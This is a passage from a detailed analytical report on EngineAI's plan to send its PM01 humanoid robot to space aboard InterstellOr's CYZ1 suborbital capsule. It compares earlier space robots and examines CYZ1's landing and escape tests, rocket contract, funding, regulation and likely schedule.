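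Dudorov's opinion is especially credible because his company built the robot and had good reason to defend it. Roscosmos had promoted the flight heavily, so its admission about the legs is also more persuasive than a rival's criticism would be.

### Vyommitra's delayed flight

Vyommitra is a robot with a human-like upper body and no legs. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) plans to fly it on G1, the first uncrewed orbital test of Gaganyaan, India's human spaceflight program. Its intended jobs include monitoring the cabin and operating switches.

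It had not flown as of early December 2026. Business Today's *Gaganyaan's first test flight is set for December* (2026) notes that officials had earlier promised the flight for December 2024 and then for December 2025. In August, IANS's *India's 1st human space mission advances after passing human‑rating tests* (2026) reported a target of the last quarter of 2026. By 20 November, the science minister, Jitendra Singh, was speaking of late December or early January, according to the Marathi newspaper Daily Kesari (2026).

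Other reports suggested that G1 would launch in February 2027. Open Magazine's *Gaganyaan mission* (2026) reports that on 24 November ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, said the rocket was ready and work on the orbital module was continuing. If G1 carries Vyommitra in early 2027, it will fly well before PM01's planned trip in 2028, but about two years late, even with a national space agency running the program.

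ISRO plans two more uncrewed flights after G1 before it launches astronauts. Vyommitra will therefore fly in a capsule without people, as Skybot did. R2 and Kirobo travelled as packed cargo. InterstellOr's plan to fly PM01 with tourists differs from all four cases and would require more proof that the robot is safe.

### Which "first" PM01 could still claim

EngineAI wants to create the "world's first humanoid robot astronaut", but R2 has a better claim to that title. R2, which NASA describes as the first human-like robot in space, got there 15 years before EngineAI's plan. It also did a job there, measuring airflow for the engineers who maintain the station's air supply.

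EngineAI could define an astronaut more strictly, as someone who works outside a spacecraft. None of the three humanoids did that, so no robot would hold the title yet, but PM01 would not earn it by sitting inside CYZ1.

Some narrower claims remain possible:

| Claim | What PM01 would have to do |
|---|---|
| First Chinese humanoid in space | Pass 100 km before any other Chinese humanoid, even if switched off |
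| First commercially sold humanoid in space | Fly as substantially the same model that customers can buy |
| First walking robot to move in space under learned control | Fly switched on, with a learned program controlling its movements |

The claim to be the first Chinese humanoid robot in space is the easiest to meet because the robot only has to get there. No Chinese humanoid has gone to space yet, but another Chinese company could send one before 2028.

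Whether PM01 would be the first commercial humanoid in space depends on what "commercial" means. Companies were involved in earlier humanoids, since General Motors helped develop R2, Toyota helped develop Kirobo, and a company built Skybot. PM01 could be the first that a school or shop can order from a catalogue. Each part EngineAI replaced for the flight would weaken that claim, because a PM01 with a special battery and new joints would be a custom-built robot, as R2 was.

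A PM01 that moved under learned control would be the most technically interesting outcome. EngineAI could demonstrate it by publishing the robot's joint movements and the commands from its control program, along with video of the flight. A claim to be first would have to specify a walking robot, because a flying robot has already used machine learning in space. "Walking" would describe only what the PM01 does on Earth, since it cannot walk in microgravity.

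### Astrobee and learned motion planning

Astrobee is a flying robot, a 30 cm cube that NASA uses for experiments inside the International Space Station. It moves with fans, so it doesn't need to hold on to anything. On 13 February 2025, a team from Stanford University tested a faster way for it to plan its movements.

A planner has to find a path that gets Astrobee to its destination facing the right way, without hitting anything or exceeding its limits on speed and force. Among the possible paths, it looks for one that uses little effort. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, write the quantity to minimise as:

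Σ uᵀRu

Here u is the list of forces and torques at one moment, R sets how heavily each counts, and Σ adds up the results over the whole path. The expression penalises large forces most because it depends on their squares.

The problem is hard because of the obstacles and the mathematics of rotation. For example, the planner could go left or right around a box, but the average of those two paths would go through it. Astrobee's software therefore improves a path in stages:

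1. It starts with a rough guess at the whole path.
2. It replaces the difficult problem with a simpler one that is accurate only near that guess.
3. It solves the simpler problem to get a better path.
4. It checks whether the new path is close enough to the old one for the simplification to hold, and rejects it if not.
5. It repeats the process until the path stops changing much and satisfies the limits, or reports a failure.

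The usual first guess is a straight line, called a cold start. The Stanford team used a neural network to make a better guess, called a warm start. They trained it to predict the ordinary planner's solutions to about 11,000 problems in a simulated station module and 2,000 on a simulated flat table.

The network is small enough to be practical for a robot with a modest computer. It takes 20 numbers that describe the start, the destination and an obstacle, and produces 76 that describe the predicted path and the forces needed to follow it.

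In the tests on the station, warm starts reduced the number of repetitions by 60% for movements that involved rotation and by 50% for paths around obstacles like those in the training data. If every repetition takes the same time and the network takes almost none, planning becomes about 2.5 times as fast with rotation and twice as fast around those obstacles.

*AI Guides Robot on the ISS for the First Time* (Tognetti, 2025) quotes Somrita Banerjee as saying that robots can "move faster and more efficiently without sacrificing safety". The measured saving was in the computation needed for planning, and the robot's speed limit stayed the same. A robot that spends less time planning can still finish a job sooner, especially if it has to plan often.

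The main safeguard was that the network only suggested a path. The ordinary planner still had to correct it and enforce the limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. A bad suggestion would therefore mostly waste time, but it could also leave the planner without a solution. The team had first tested the software on a robot sliding over a granite table at NASA's Ames Research Center.

Banerjee and colleagues call this the first use of machine-learning-based control in the station's microgravity. In a test three months later, Chapin and colleagues gave a learned program more direct control of Astrobee. Both experiments support one part of EngineAI's case, that AI can be useful in a spacecraft. But planning PM01's movements would be a much larger problem. Astrobee's body stays the same shape while it flies, whereas PM01 has more than 20 joints, and each movement of a limb turns the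 rest of the robot.

### What the cases say about human shape

Canada's Dextre, a two-armed robot 3.5 m tall, has worked outside the International Space Station since 2008, often under control from Earth. It doesn't look human, but it has done far more repair work in space than any humanoid. The best argument for a humanoid is still that the station was built for people.

However, Dextre was designed for equipment with fittings that suit a robot. Ahlstrom and colleagues argue that R2 could do jobs that then required astronauts, because its hands could use their tools. It might prepare a worksite before a spacewalk and clear up afterwards, saving up to 90 minutes at each end. It could also move the foot restraints that hold astronauts in place, or push aside soft covers to inspect a leak.

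These plans were for an outdoor version of R2 that never flew. The evidence from inside the station is more limited, but it supports human-like hands. R2 used an airflow meter and a scanner made for people, and operated ordinary switches. Human-like arms also made remote control easier because the robot could copy an astronaut's movements directly.

Earlier robots provide weak evidence that human-like legs are useful in space. Russia immobilised Skybot's legs, and ISRO built Vyommitra without any. NASA gave R2 two long limbs with clamps, designed to climb along handrails and then hold the robot steady while it worked with its hands. These limbs could bend in ways a person's cannot and had little in common with human legs, although they are sometimes used as evidence for a humanoid with legs.

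Engineers could replace PM01's feet with clamps, which would make use of its strong motors. But the legs would still add mass and take up room in a crowded module. By the masses assumed earlier, they make up about 16 kg of PM01's 42 kg. EngineAI would also have to write new control software for climbing, so it would lose much of the benefit of having a robot that already walks well.

PM01 has capable walking legs, which none of the earlier missions needed, but lacks hands like the ones R2 used for most of its useful work. For work on a space station, an upper body with two good hands and a clamp at the waist would be a better starting point.

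Astrobee, a small flying robot without a human form, can reach places that a fixed torso cannot, but it is poorly suited to using an astronaut's tools. NASA planned to have R2 and Astrobee find and fetch a cargo bag together in a demonstration due in August 2020. The plan was sensible because Astrobee could search while R2, which is larger and has hands, did the lifting. R2 did not return to the station, so it could not do the job there.

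### NASA's humanoids and the Moon

Legs make more sense on the Moon, which has about one-sixth of Earth's gravity. A 42 kg PM01 would weigh about as much there as a 7 kg object does on Earth. That is enough for walking, and feet can step over rocks and climb steps that would stop some wheels. Klein and Roberts's simulated Unitree G1 could learn to walk there, but a real robot would also have to deal with abrasive dust.

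NASA's Dexterous Robotics Team in Houston is working on humanoids to help astronauts on the Moon and perhaps Mars. Its leader, Shaun Azimi, told NASA that the team aimed to make exploration safer and more sustainable without replacing human explorers, Paul reported. The team draws on its experience with R2 and with Valkyrie, a two-legged robot from 2013. Valkyrie is 1.87 m tall and weighs 129 kg, and its battery lasts about an hour.

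The work is still at an early stage. A picture in Grimm (2026), in *Reliable Robots*, shows Valkyrie lifting a duffel bag while a man in a virtual reality headset apparently controls it. Having a robot copy a person's movements works well when the operator is nearby. According to *NASA готовит робота Valkyrie к освоению Луны*, signal delays for robots on the Moon or Mars range from a few seconds to more than 20 minutes. With such delays, a robot has to notice that a bag is slipping and react before its operator can see the problem.

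The same article describes iMETRO, a site where NASA simulates conditions at a lunar or Martian base to test robots and their software. Suggested jobs include inspecting damaged equipment and repairing the outside of space stations, similar to those in EngineAI's announcement. NASA's interest shows that experienced engineers take these uses seriously, but development can take a long time. NASA finished Valkyrie in 2013 and was still preparing such robots for space in 2026.

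NASA (2026) explained in an October update that rovers have a crucial role in the first years of its planned Moon Base. Rovers suit early work because they can carry heavy loads and don't fall over. A humanoid would be more useful later, once there are doors, tools and equipment for it to use.

### Other Chinese space robots in 2026

Two other Chinese projects copy only part of the human form. At the World Robot Conference in August, China's state space industry showed Xiaocheng, a "centaur" with human-like arms and hands on a base that combines wheels and legs. ITHome (2026), citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that the robot can climb stairs and travel at almost 20 km/h. It is meant mainly for rescue work on Earth, and ITHome described work in space only as a future possibility.

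The plan for SpaceClaw is more definite. In August, three Chinese companies announced the small spacecraft, which has two flexible arms and an AI model to plan the arms' movements. They aimed to complete a first test in orbit within six months, according to the company announcement in 机器之心's *WRC压轴* (2026). One partner says its flexible arm has already carried out a simulated refuelling test in orbit.

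The planned safeguards resemble those on Astrobee. In the first phase, the AI model would only choose a strategy, and conventional flight controllers would operate the arm motors and thrusters. A separate safety system would enforce limits on contact force, collision distance and energy use.

SpaceClaw's announcement is still a statement of intent, and six months is very little time to prepare an orbital mission. But it includes some details that EngineAI left out, such as the robot's first task, which is to approach a moving object, touch it gently and hold it steady. The companies also plan to release a simulation and some of their flight data. If they do, EngineAI could use both to study how a floating robot reacts when its arms touch something, well before PM01 boards CYZ1.

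## The CYZ1 spacecraft and its test record

CYZ1 has not yet flown. By November 2026, InterstellOr had tested the capsule's landing system and parts of its escape system on the ground, and had just signed its first contract with a rocket company.

### The planned flight

CYZ1 would be 4 m wide and weigh about 8 tonnes, with 21 cubic metres of space inside, according to Zhao. It consists of a crew module and a standby escape capsule. A flight would go as follows:

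1. A small rocket carries CYZ1 to an altitude of about 70 km, where the two separate.
2. CYZ1 coasts upwards without an engine and crosses the Kármán line. It could reach as high as 200 km.
3. It falls back into thicker air, which slows it down.
4. Several large parachutes open.
5. Gas thrusters and an energy-absorbing base soften the touchdown, about 20 minutes after lift-off.

Passengers would be weightless from separation until the air begins to slow the capsule. The length of this period depends on how far CYZ1 climbs after separation:

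t = 2√(2h/g)

Here t is the time in seconds, h is the height gained in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To gain a height h, the capsule must start at a speed of √(2gh). Gravity reduces that speed by g every second, so the climb lasts √(2h/g) seconds, and the fall back to 70 km lasts just as long.

The table uses 9.5 metres per second squared for g, a little less than at sea level. It assumes that CYZ1 flies straight up and that the rocket stops pushing at separation.

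| Peak altitude | Height gained | Speed at separation | Weightless time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 30 km | 0.75 km per second | 2.6 minutes |
| 120 km | 50 km | 0.97 km per second | 3.4 minutes |
| 150 km | 80 km | 1.2 km per second | 4.3 minutes |
| 200 km | 130 km | 1.6 km per second | 5.5 minutes |

These times roughly match InterstellOr's promise of three to six minutes. Three minutes would require a peak of about 108 km, and six about 224 km, which is slightly above the capsule's stated limit. Zhao reported "about three minutes" from the company's presentation in Chengdu, so flights will probably be near the lower end of the range.

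Weightlessness would also be incomplete at first. The air at 70 km is about 15,000 times thinner than at sea level, but on the fastest flight in the table, drag would still decelerate the capsule at roughly 1.6% of normal gravity. About 13 seconds later, at 90 km, the deceleration would be below 0.1%.

The speeds in the table are between a tenth and a fifth of orbital speed, so CYZ1 would have 1% to 4% of the kinetic energy of the same capsule in orbit. That rules out a trip to a space station, but it makes the return much easier because a heat shield would have to dissipate far less energy.

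### What a robot experiment could measure

If PM01 floated free, it could repeat a simple arm-swinging test during the flight. If each trial took 20 seconds, it would have time for about eight on a flight to 100 km and 16 on a flight to 200 km. Engineers could use the results to correct their estimates of the robot's masses and to check how well a learned controller works in weightlessness.

PM01 could also try to stop a slow spin, or reach for a rail if EngineAI fitted it with a hand. Its sensors could record launch vibration and landing forces even if its motors stayed off.

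Engineers would need to measure the capsule's rotation, or they might mistake it for the robot's. They would also have to keep other passengers out of the way, because a full cabin has only 3.5 cubic metres per seat.

The flight would be too short to test reliability. If PM01 completed 16 trials without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in six, because a robot with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. That would not be enough evidence to let a robot release its grip outside a station.

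Engineers would also learn almost nothing about how grease, plastics or cooling perform in a vacuum, because PM01 would spend the whole trip in cabin air. The longest flight in the table provides less than a tenth as much weightless time as a single orbit.

### The landing tests

InterstellOr joined the main parts of a 5-tonne test capsule in mid-November 2025. China in Space's *Test Tourism Space Capsule Conducts First Drop Evaluations* (2026) describes three trials over the following two months.

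| Date | Trial | What InterstellOr checked |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Fired gas from a nozzle in the base while the capsule hung from a crane | Most of the gas went downwards, and the jet did not tilt the capsule badly |
| Early January 2026 | Repeated the hanging test | Improvements to the computers that control the gas |
| 18 January 2026 | Dropped the capsule about 3 m onto a dozen airbags, with the gas system firing | The gas and computers reacted quickly enough, and loads on the structure stayed within limits |

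CGTN reported that InterstellOr chose the 3 m drop height so that the capsule would hit the ground at the same speed as it would under its main parachute. An object that falls 3 m lands at about 7.7 metres per second, or 28 km/h.

InterstellOr says the load on the capsule stayed below 5 g, or five times normal gravity. To stop the capsule from 7.7 metres per second within that limit, the gas and airbags would have to slow it over at least 60 cm. At 5 g, PM01 would press on its seat like a 210 kg weight. The load would be brief, and a well-fitted seat would spread it over the robot's body.

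The team also strapped an egg into a seat and recovered it intact. The egg made a good public demonstration, but an egg can survive a hard landing with good enough padding. Readings from the seat and the capsule's structure would be much better evidence, but InterstellOr has published only the 5 g limit.

The test only partly simulated a real landing, though CGTN repeated the company's view that it "faithfully simulated the actual landing". The crane released the capsule straight down, whereas a capsule under parachutes drifts sideways in the wind and may land on a slope, where it could tip over. The test capsule was also 3 tonnes lighter than the planned spacecraft. If CYZ1 lands with its full 8 tonnes at the same speed, the system will have to absorb 60% more energy than in the test.

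The trials are still engineering progress. A crewed capsule needs a soft landing, and InterstellOr built large hardware and tested it in stages, with changes between stages.

### Ground tests of the escape system

An escape system carries people away from a failing rocket. InterstellOr received a patent for a reusable design in July 2024, according to 日照新闻网's *从童年饼干，到宇宙饼干* (2026), a promotional article about a biscuit maker who has bought a ticket. By August 2026, the company had tested the thrusters that turn and push the escape capsule.

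财闻's *穿越者创始人雷诗情* (2026), a report on a speech by InterstellOr's founder, Lei Shiqing, gives a longer list three months later. InterstellOr had by then also completed:

- a static test of the escape capsule, in which engineers load the structure to check its strength
- a modal test, in which they find the frequencies at which it naturally vibrates
- a joint test of the flight control system
- a test of active heat protection

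The longer list suggests steady work between August and November. All of the results come from the company, and none of the tests took place in flight.

China's state program shows how much remains. *梦舟载人飞船零高度逃逸飞行试验成功* (2025), a newspaper explainer on the new state capsule Mengzhou, describes two kinds of escape flight. In a zero-altitude test, the capsule escapes from the launch pad. It has very little time, and has to get high enough for its parachutes to open. In a test at maximum dynamic pressure, it escapes during the climb, when the air pushes hardest on the vehicle. Dynamic pressure is:

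q = ½ρv²

Here ρ is air density and v is the rocket's speed. A rocket gains speed as the air gets thinner, so the pressure rises at first and then falls. An escape near the peak is difficult because the thrusters have to pull the capsule away when air resistance is strongest.

Mengzhou passed the zero-altitude test in June 2025. *Mengzhou escape trial lays groundwork for crewed lunar mission* (Jiang, 2025) called it China's first such test in 27 years. The test at maximum dynamic pressure followed on 11 February 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *China comes a step closer to crewed moon mission*). A state program with decades of experience needed almost eight months between the two tests. InterstellOr has not announced either test for CYZ1.

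### The remaining work

吴's list of remaining work includes full-system flights, escape tests, life support and heat protection. InterstellOr lists heat protection among its completed tests, but both can be right, because a ground test of one part does not prove that the whole capsule will survive re-entry. The landing depends on parachutes, yet neither the January trials nor the November list includes a parachute test.

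InterstellOr plans to begin system flight tests in 2027. The two uncrewed flights are due "before the end of 2028", according to Zhao. Read literally, this schedule allows the first crewed flight to slip into 2029 even if the test flights stay on schedule.

Two flights would be very few, because a fault that destroyed one flight in ten would still leave CYZ1 an 81% chance of completing both. Blue Origin, the American company whose New Shepard capsule most resembles CYZ1, lost a rocket on New Shepard's 23rd mission, in September 2022. The escape system carried the uncrewed capsule to a safe landing.

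According to 吴's article, spacecraft usually go through dozens or even more than a hundred trials before they carry people, including flights, tests in extreme conditions and deliberate faults. 吴 describes an unnamed Chinese suborbital project that plans "several" successful uncrewed flights before a crewed one, and considers it still far from a crewed flight and official approval.

### PM01 on an uncrewed flight

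Companies and space agencies often put instrumented dummies in the seats of new spacecraft. Blue Origin flew one called Mannequin Skywalker on New Shepard in December 2017. SpaceX sent Ripley to the International Space Station in March 2019, on the first flight of its Crew Dragon capsule, and NASA sent Commander Moonikin Campos on an uncrewed trip around the Moon in 2022. Sensors in and around the dummies record the forces, vibration or radiation that a person would experience.

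PM01 could ride the same way, but it would be a poor replacement for a proper dummy. It is much shorter and lighter than most adults, and its rigid joints do not bend like a human neck or spine. InterstellOr could put dummies in some of the six seats and PM01 in another.

An uncrewed flight would avoid any danger to passengers and let engineers mount cameras in parts of the cabin that tourists would otherwise occupy. A battery fire could still destroy the capsule, so the robot would need a small, well-tested battery. If the flight failed, losing a mass-produced robot would matter little compared with losing the spacecraft.

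Flying PM01 alone in a test capsule would probably also get it into space sooner, because the robot would not have to wait for CYZ1 to be made safe enough for people, which is the hardest part of the schedule. The main disadvantage for the two companies might be less publicity, since a robot alone would attract less attention than one sitting beside an actor.

Another Chinese company may get a robot to space first. CAS Space, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, plans to fly its Lihong-2 spacecraft to about 100 km in the first quarter of 2027. According to China Daily's *Chinese firm plans flight test of reusable spacecraft next year* (2026), the payloads will include "intelligent robots". CAS Space has not said whether any of them is a humanoid. If one is, it could become the first Chinese humanoid in space well before CYZ1 flies, and PM01 would lose the distinction it could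 most easily claim.

### A rocket for CYZ1

On 10 November 2026, 第一财经's *穿越者* (2026) reported that InterstellOr had opened a standing tender for 30 crewed launches, with deposits for the firms it selects. At a conference on 25 November, InterstellOr signed a contract with Weiguang Qihang, a Beijing rocket startup.

Weiguang Qihang was founded only in March 2025. 投资界's *一位90后造火箭* (2026) describes its main project, Weiguang-1, as a medium-sized rocket with a carbon-fibre body and an advanced, efficient methane engine. The founder, Gao Huan, spent 12 years at the state academy that builds China's launch rockets. But in July the company was still raising money to speed up development of the rocket and its engine, according to 财联社's *微光启航完成亿元天使++轮融资* (2026).

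If Weiguang-1 launches CYZ1, InterstellOr will depend on both a new capsule and a new rocket. A delay to either would delay the flight, and regulators would need evidence that both are safe. The tender allows other suppliers, so InterstellOr could choose a rocket with a better record.

The price is another reason for caution. *对话穿越者雷诗情* (2026), 投中网's interview with Lei, puts the total value of the 30 launches at 150 million yuan. That is 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per launch, less than a third of the 18 million yuan that six full-price tickets would bring in. A company could hardly build a new rocket for each flight at that price, so the plan almost certainly needs a reusable one.

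Lei says she founded InterstellOr in 2023 because she expected Chinese reusable rockets to be ready within three or four years. 财闻 reports that China recovered a Long March 10B at sea with a net in July 2026 and the first stage of a Zhuque-3 on land in August. Her forecast was about right for the country's rocket industry, but neither rocket comes from the supplier she has signed.

The rest of her forecast fits the advertised date less well. She told 投中网 that she had expected joint trials with rockets by "around 2028". If those trials begin in 2028, InterstellOr will have to complete its uncrewed flights, study the data, fix any faults and obtain approval within months to carry passengers that year.

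### InterstellOr's money

In August 2026, InterstellOr completed another funding round. 证券时报's *穿越者完成Pre-A+轮融资* names Sichuan Guojing, Jinda Capital, Zhongtian Huifu and QF Capital as investors but gives no amount. QF Capital was behind the December 2024 round, and Zhongtian Huifu was investing for the third round in a row. Zhongtian Huifu has also invested in Weiguang Qihang, so it stands to gain from both sides of the launch contract.

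The known sums are small for a crewed spacecraft. The 30 million yuan from December 2024 is a fifth of the value of the planned launches. Deposits of 10% from 20 customers would give InterstellOr another 6 million yuan, and their full fares would total 60 million. Filling 30 flights would take 180 passengers.

Virgin Galactic, which flies tourists in an air-launched spaceplane, gives an idea of the possible costs. It lost about $120.6 million (roughly 840 million yuan) in the first half of 2026 and earned only $361,000, according to 吴's article. InterstellOr should need less, because Virgin Galactic is a larger organisation and had about 675 customers waiting. But 30 million yuan is not enough to develop and fly a passenger spacecraft, so InterstellOr's flight date depends on raising much more.

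The August round will pay for InterstellOr's work on CYZ1 and its flight tests, and for early research on the orbital CYZ2. At the November conference, Lei described a reusable ship that would carry 20 tonnes or at least ten people to orbit, with a later version for the Moon. These plans may attract investors who see little profit in short tourist flights, but they also add work for a small company that has not yet flown anything.

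### Rules for flying passengers

China has no established record of approving private passenger flights to space. In April 2026 the national space agency and the market regulator issued version 1.0 of a system of standards for commercial space, which covers six areas, including the development of rockets and satellites, launch and tracking, and services in space. Yang An, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, said in 吴's article that China was using these standards, quality inspections and tests of each system to gradually build its ability to supervise commercial crewed flight.

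Yang argues that a business needs a real flight record, proven ways to deal with faults, and insurance before it can move from selling tickets to regular flights. InterstellOr has no flight record yet, and without one it could not easily prove that it can deal with faults or get insurance.

The choice of rules could change the date of the first crewed flight by years. American law has let private passengers fly at their own risk after the company explains the dangers, without requiring the government to certify that the spacecraft is safe for them. An approval process closer to the one for airliners would take longer, because officials would need to examine the design and far more test results. *Chinese space tourism startup eyes 2028 for 1st crewed mission* notes that InterstellOr's schedule depends on development, testing and certification.

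PM01 might count as cargo under the rules. That would simplify its approval, but InterstellOr would still have to show that the robot did not endanger the people beside it.

### CAS Space's flights and delay

CAS Space is ahead of InterstellOr. On 12 January 2026, six days before the CYZ1 drop test, its Lihong-1 flew to about 120 km and returned a capsule by parachute. Xinhua's *Commercial recoverable spacecraft completes test flight in China* (2026) reported that the payloads included rose seeds and a device for 3D printing metal with a laser. Feng's *SYSU powers key flight test for reusable launch vehicles* (2026) explained that Sun Yat-sen University helped test software that recalculates the rocket's path during flight.

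CAS Space said its seeds spent 300 seconds in space. By the formula above, a craft that peaks at 120 km spends only about 130 seconds above the Kármán line, or 205 seconds above 70 km. The company was probably counting time at lower altitudes too. All such figures, including those for CYZ1, call for caution because companies can choose the altitude at which they start counting.

Lihong-1 had no life support or escape system for a crew. CAS Space is developing both, and Lihong-2 is meant to carry up to seven passengers eventually. By October 2026, the company's engineers had finished Lihong-2's design and wind tunnel tests and were test-firing engines, but its first flight has slipped to 2027, according to the SatNews headline *CAS Space Delays Maiden Flight of Reusable Lihong-2 Suborbital Rocket to 2027* (2026). CAS Space builds its own rockets and has already recovered a capsule from space,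 so its delay is a reason to doubt InterstellOr's tighter schedule.

### From first tests to passengers

The experience of the two companies that have sold suborbital flights to tourists also points to a later date.

| Spacecraft | First test flight | First people or customers | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Shepard (Blue Origin) | April 2015 | First people aboard, July 2021 | Over 6 years |
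| SpaceShipTwo (Virgin Galactic) | October 2010, as a glider | First commercial flight, June 2023 | Over 12 years |
| CYZ1 (InterstellOr) | Planned for 2027 | Planned for around 2028 | 1 to 2 years |

New Shepard is the better comparison, since it is also a capsule on top of a rocket. Blue Origin flew it 15 times without people before it carried the company's founder Jeff Bezos and three others. The company had tested the escape system from a launch pad in 2012 and in flight in 2016.

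SpaceShipTwo needs pilots, so Virgin Galactic could not start with uncrewed flights. One broke up during a test in 2014, killing the co-pilot and delaying the program by years. CYZ1's flight is much simpler, so its program should not take as long.

A faster schedule is possible. NASA first flew an uncrewed Mercury capsule successfully on a Redstone rocket in December 1960, and launched Alan Shepard on a suborbital flight less than five months later. But NASA had government money and had already tested Mercury's escape system in flight on smaller rockets. It also accepted risks for a military test pilot that a company should not take with tourists.

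Lei is confident mainly because China's state program has flown people for decades without losing anyone. She argues that the technology is mature and her company can combine it with a growing supply of private rockets. She has a point about suborbital flight, which is far easier than the orbital missions some of her engineers worked on. InterstellOr has also attracted suppliers. More than 50 rocket and component companies and nearly 80 investment firms attended its November conference, according to 投中网.

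A national safety record is earned by particular spacecraft, rockets and organisations. CYZ1 is a new design with a new landing system, so InterstellOr will have to build its own record. Suppliers' interest shows that they would like the work, but it doesn't show that a rocket is ready to carry people.

A crewed flight in 2028 therefore looks unlikely, and the early 2030s are more realistic. Liu Yuzhang, the founder of a Chinese space industry news service, expects China to match the United States in commercial space tourism between 2030 and 2035. A first uncrewed flight of CYZ1 in 2028 is more plausible, if InterstellOr raises enough money and its rocket is ready. An in-flight escape test would be the best early sign of progress toward a crewed flight. If InterstellOr has not completed one by the end of 2027, passengers will almost certainly not fly in 2028.
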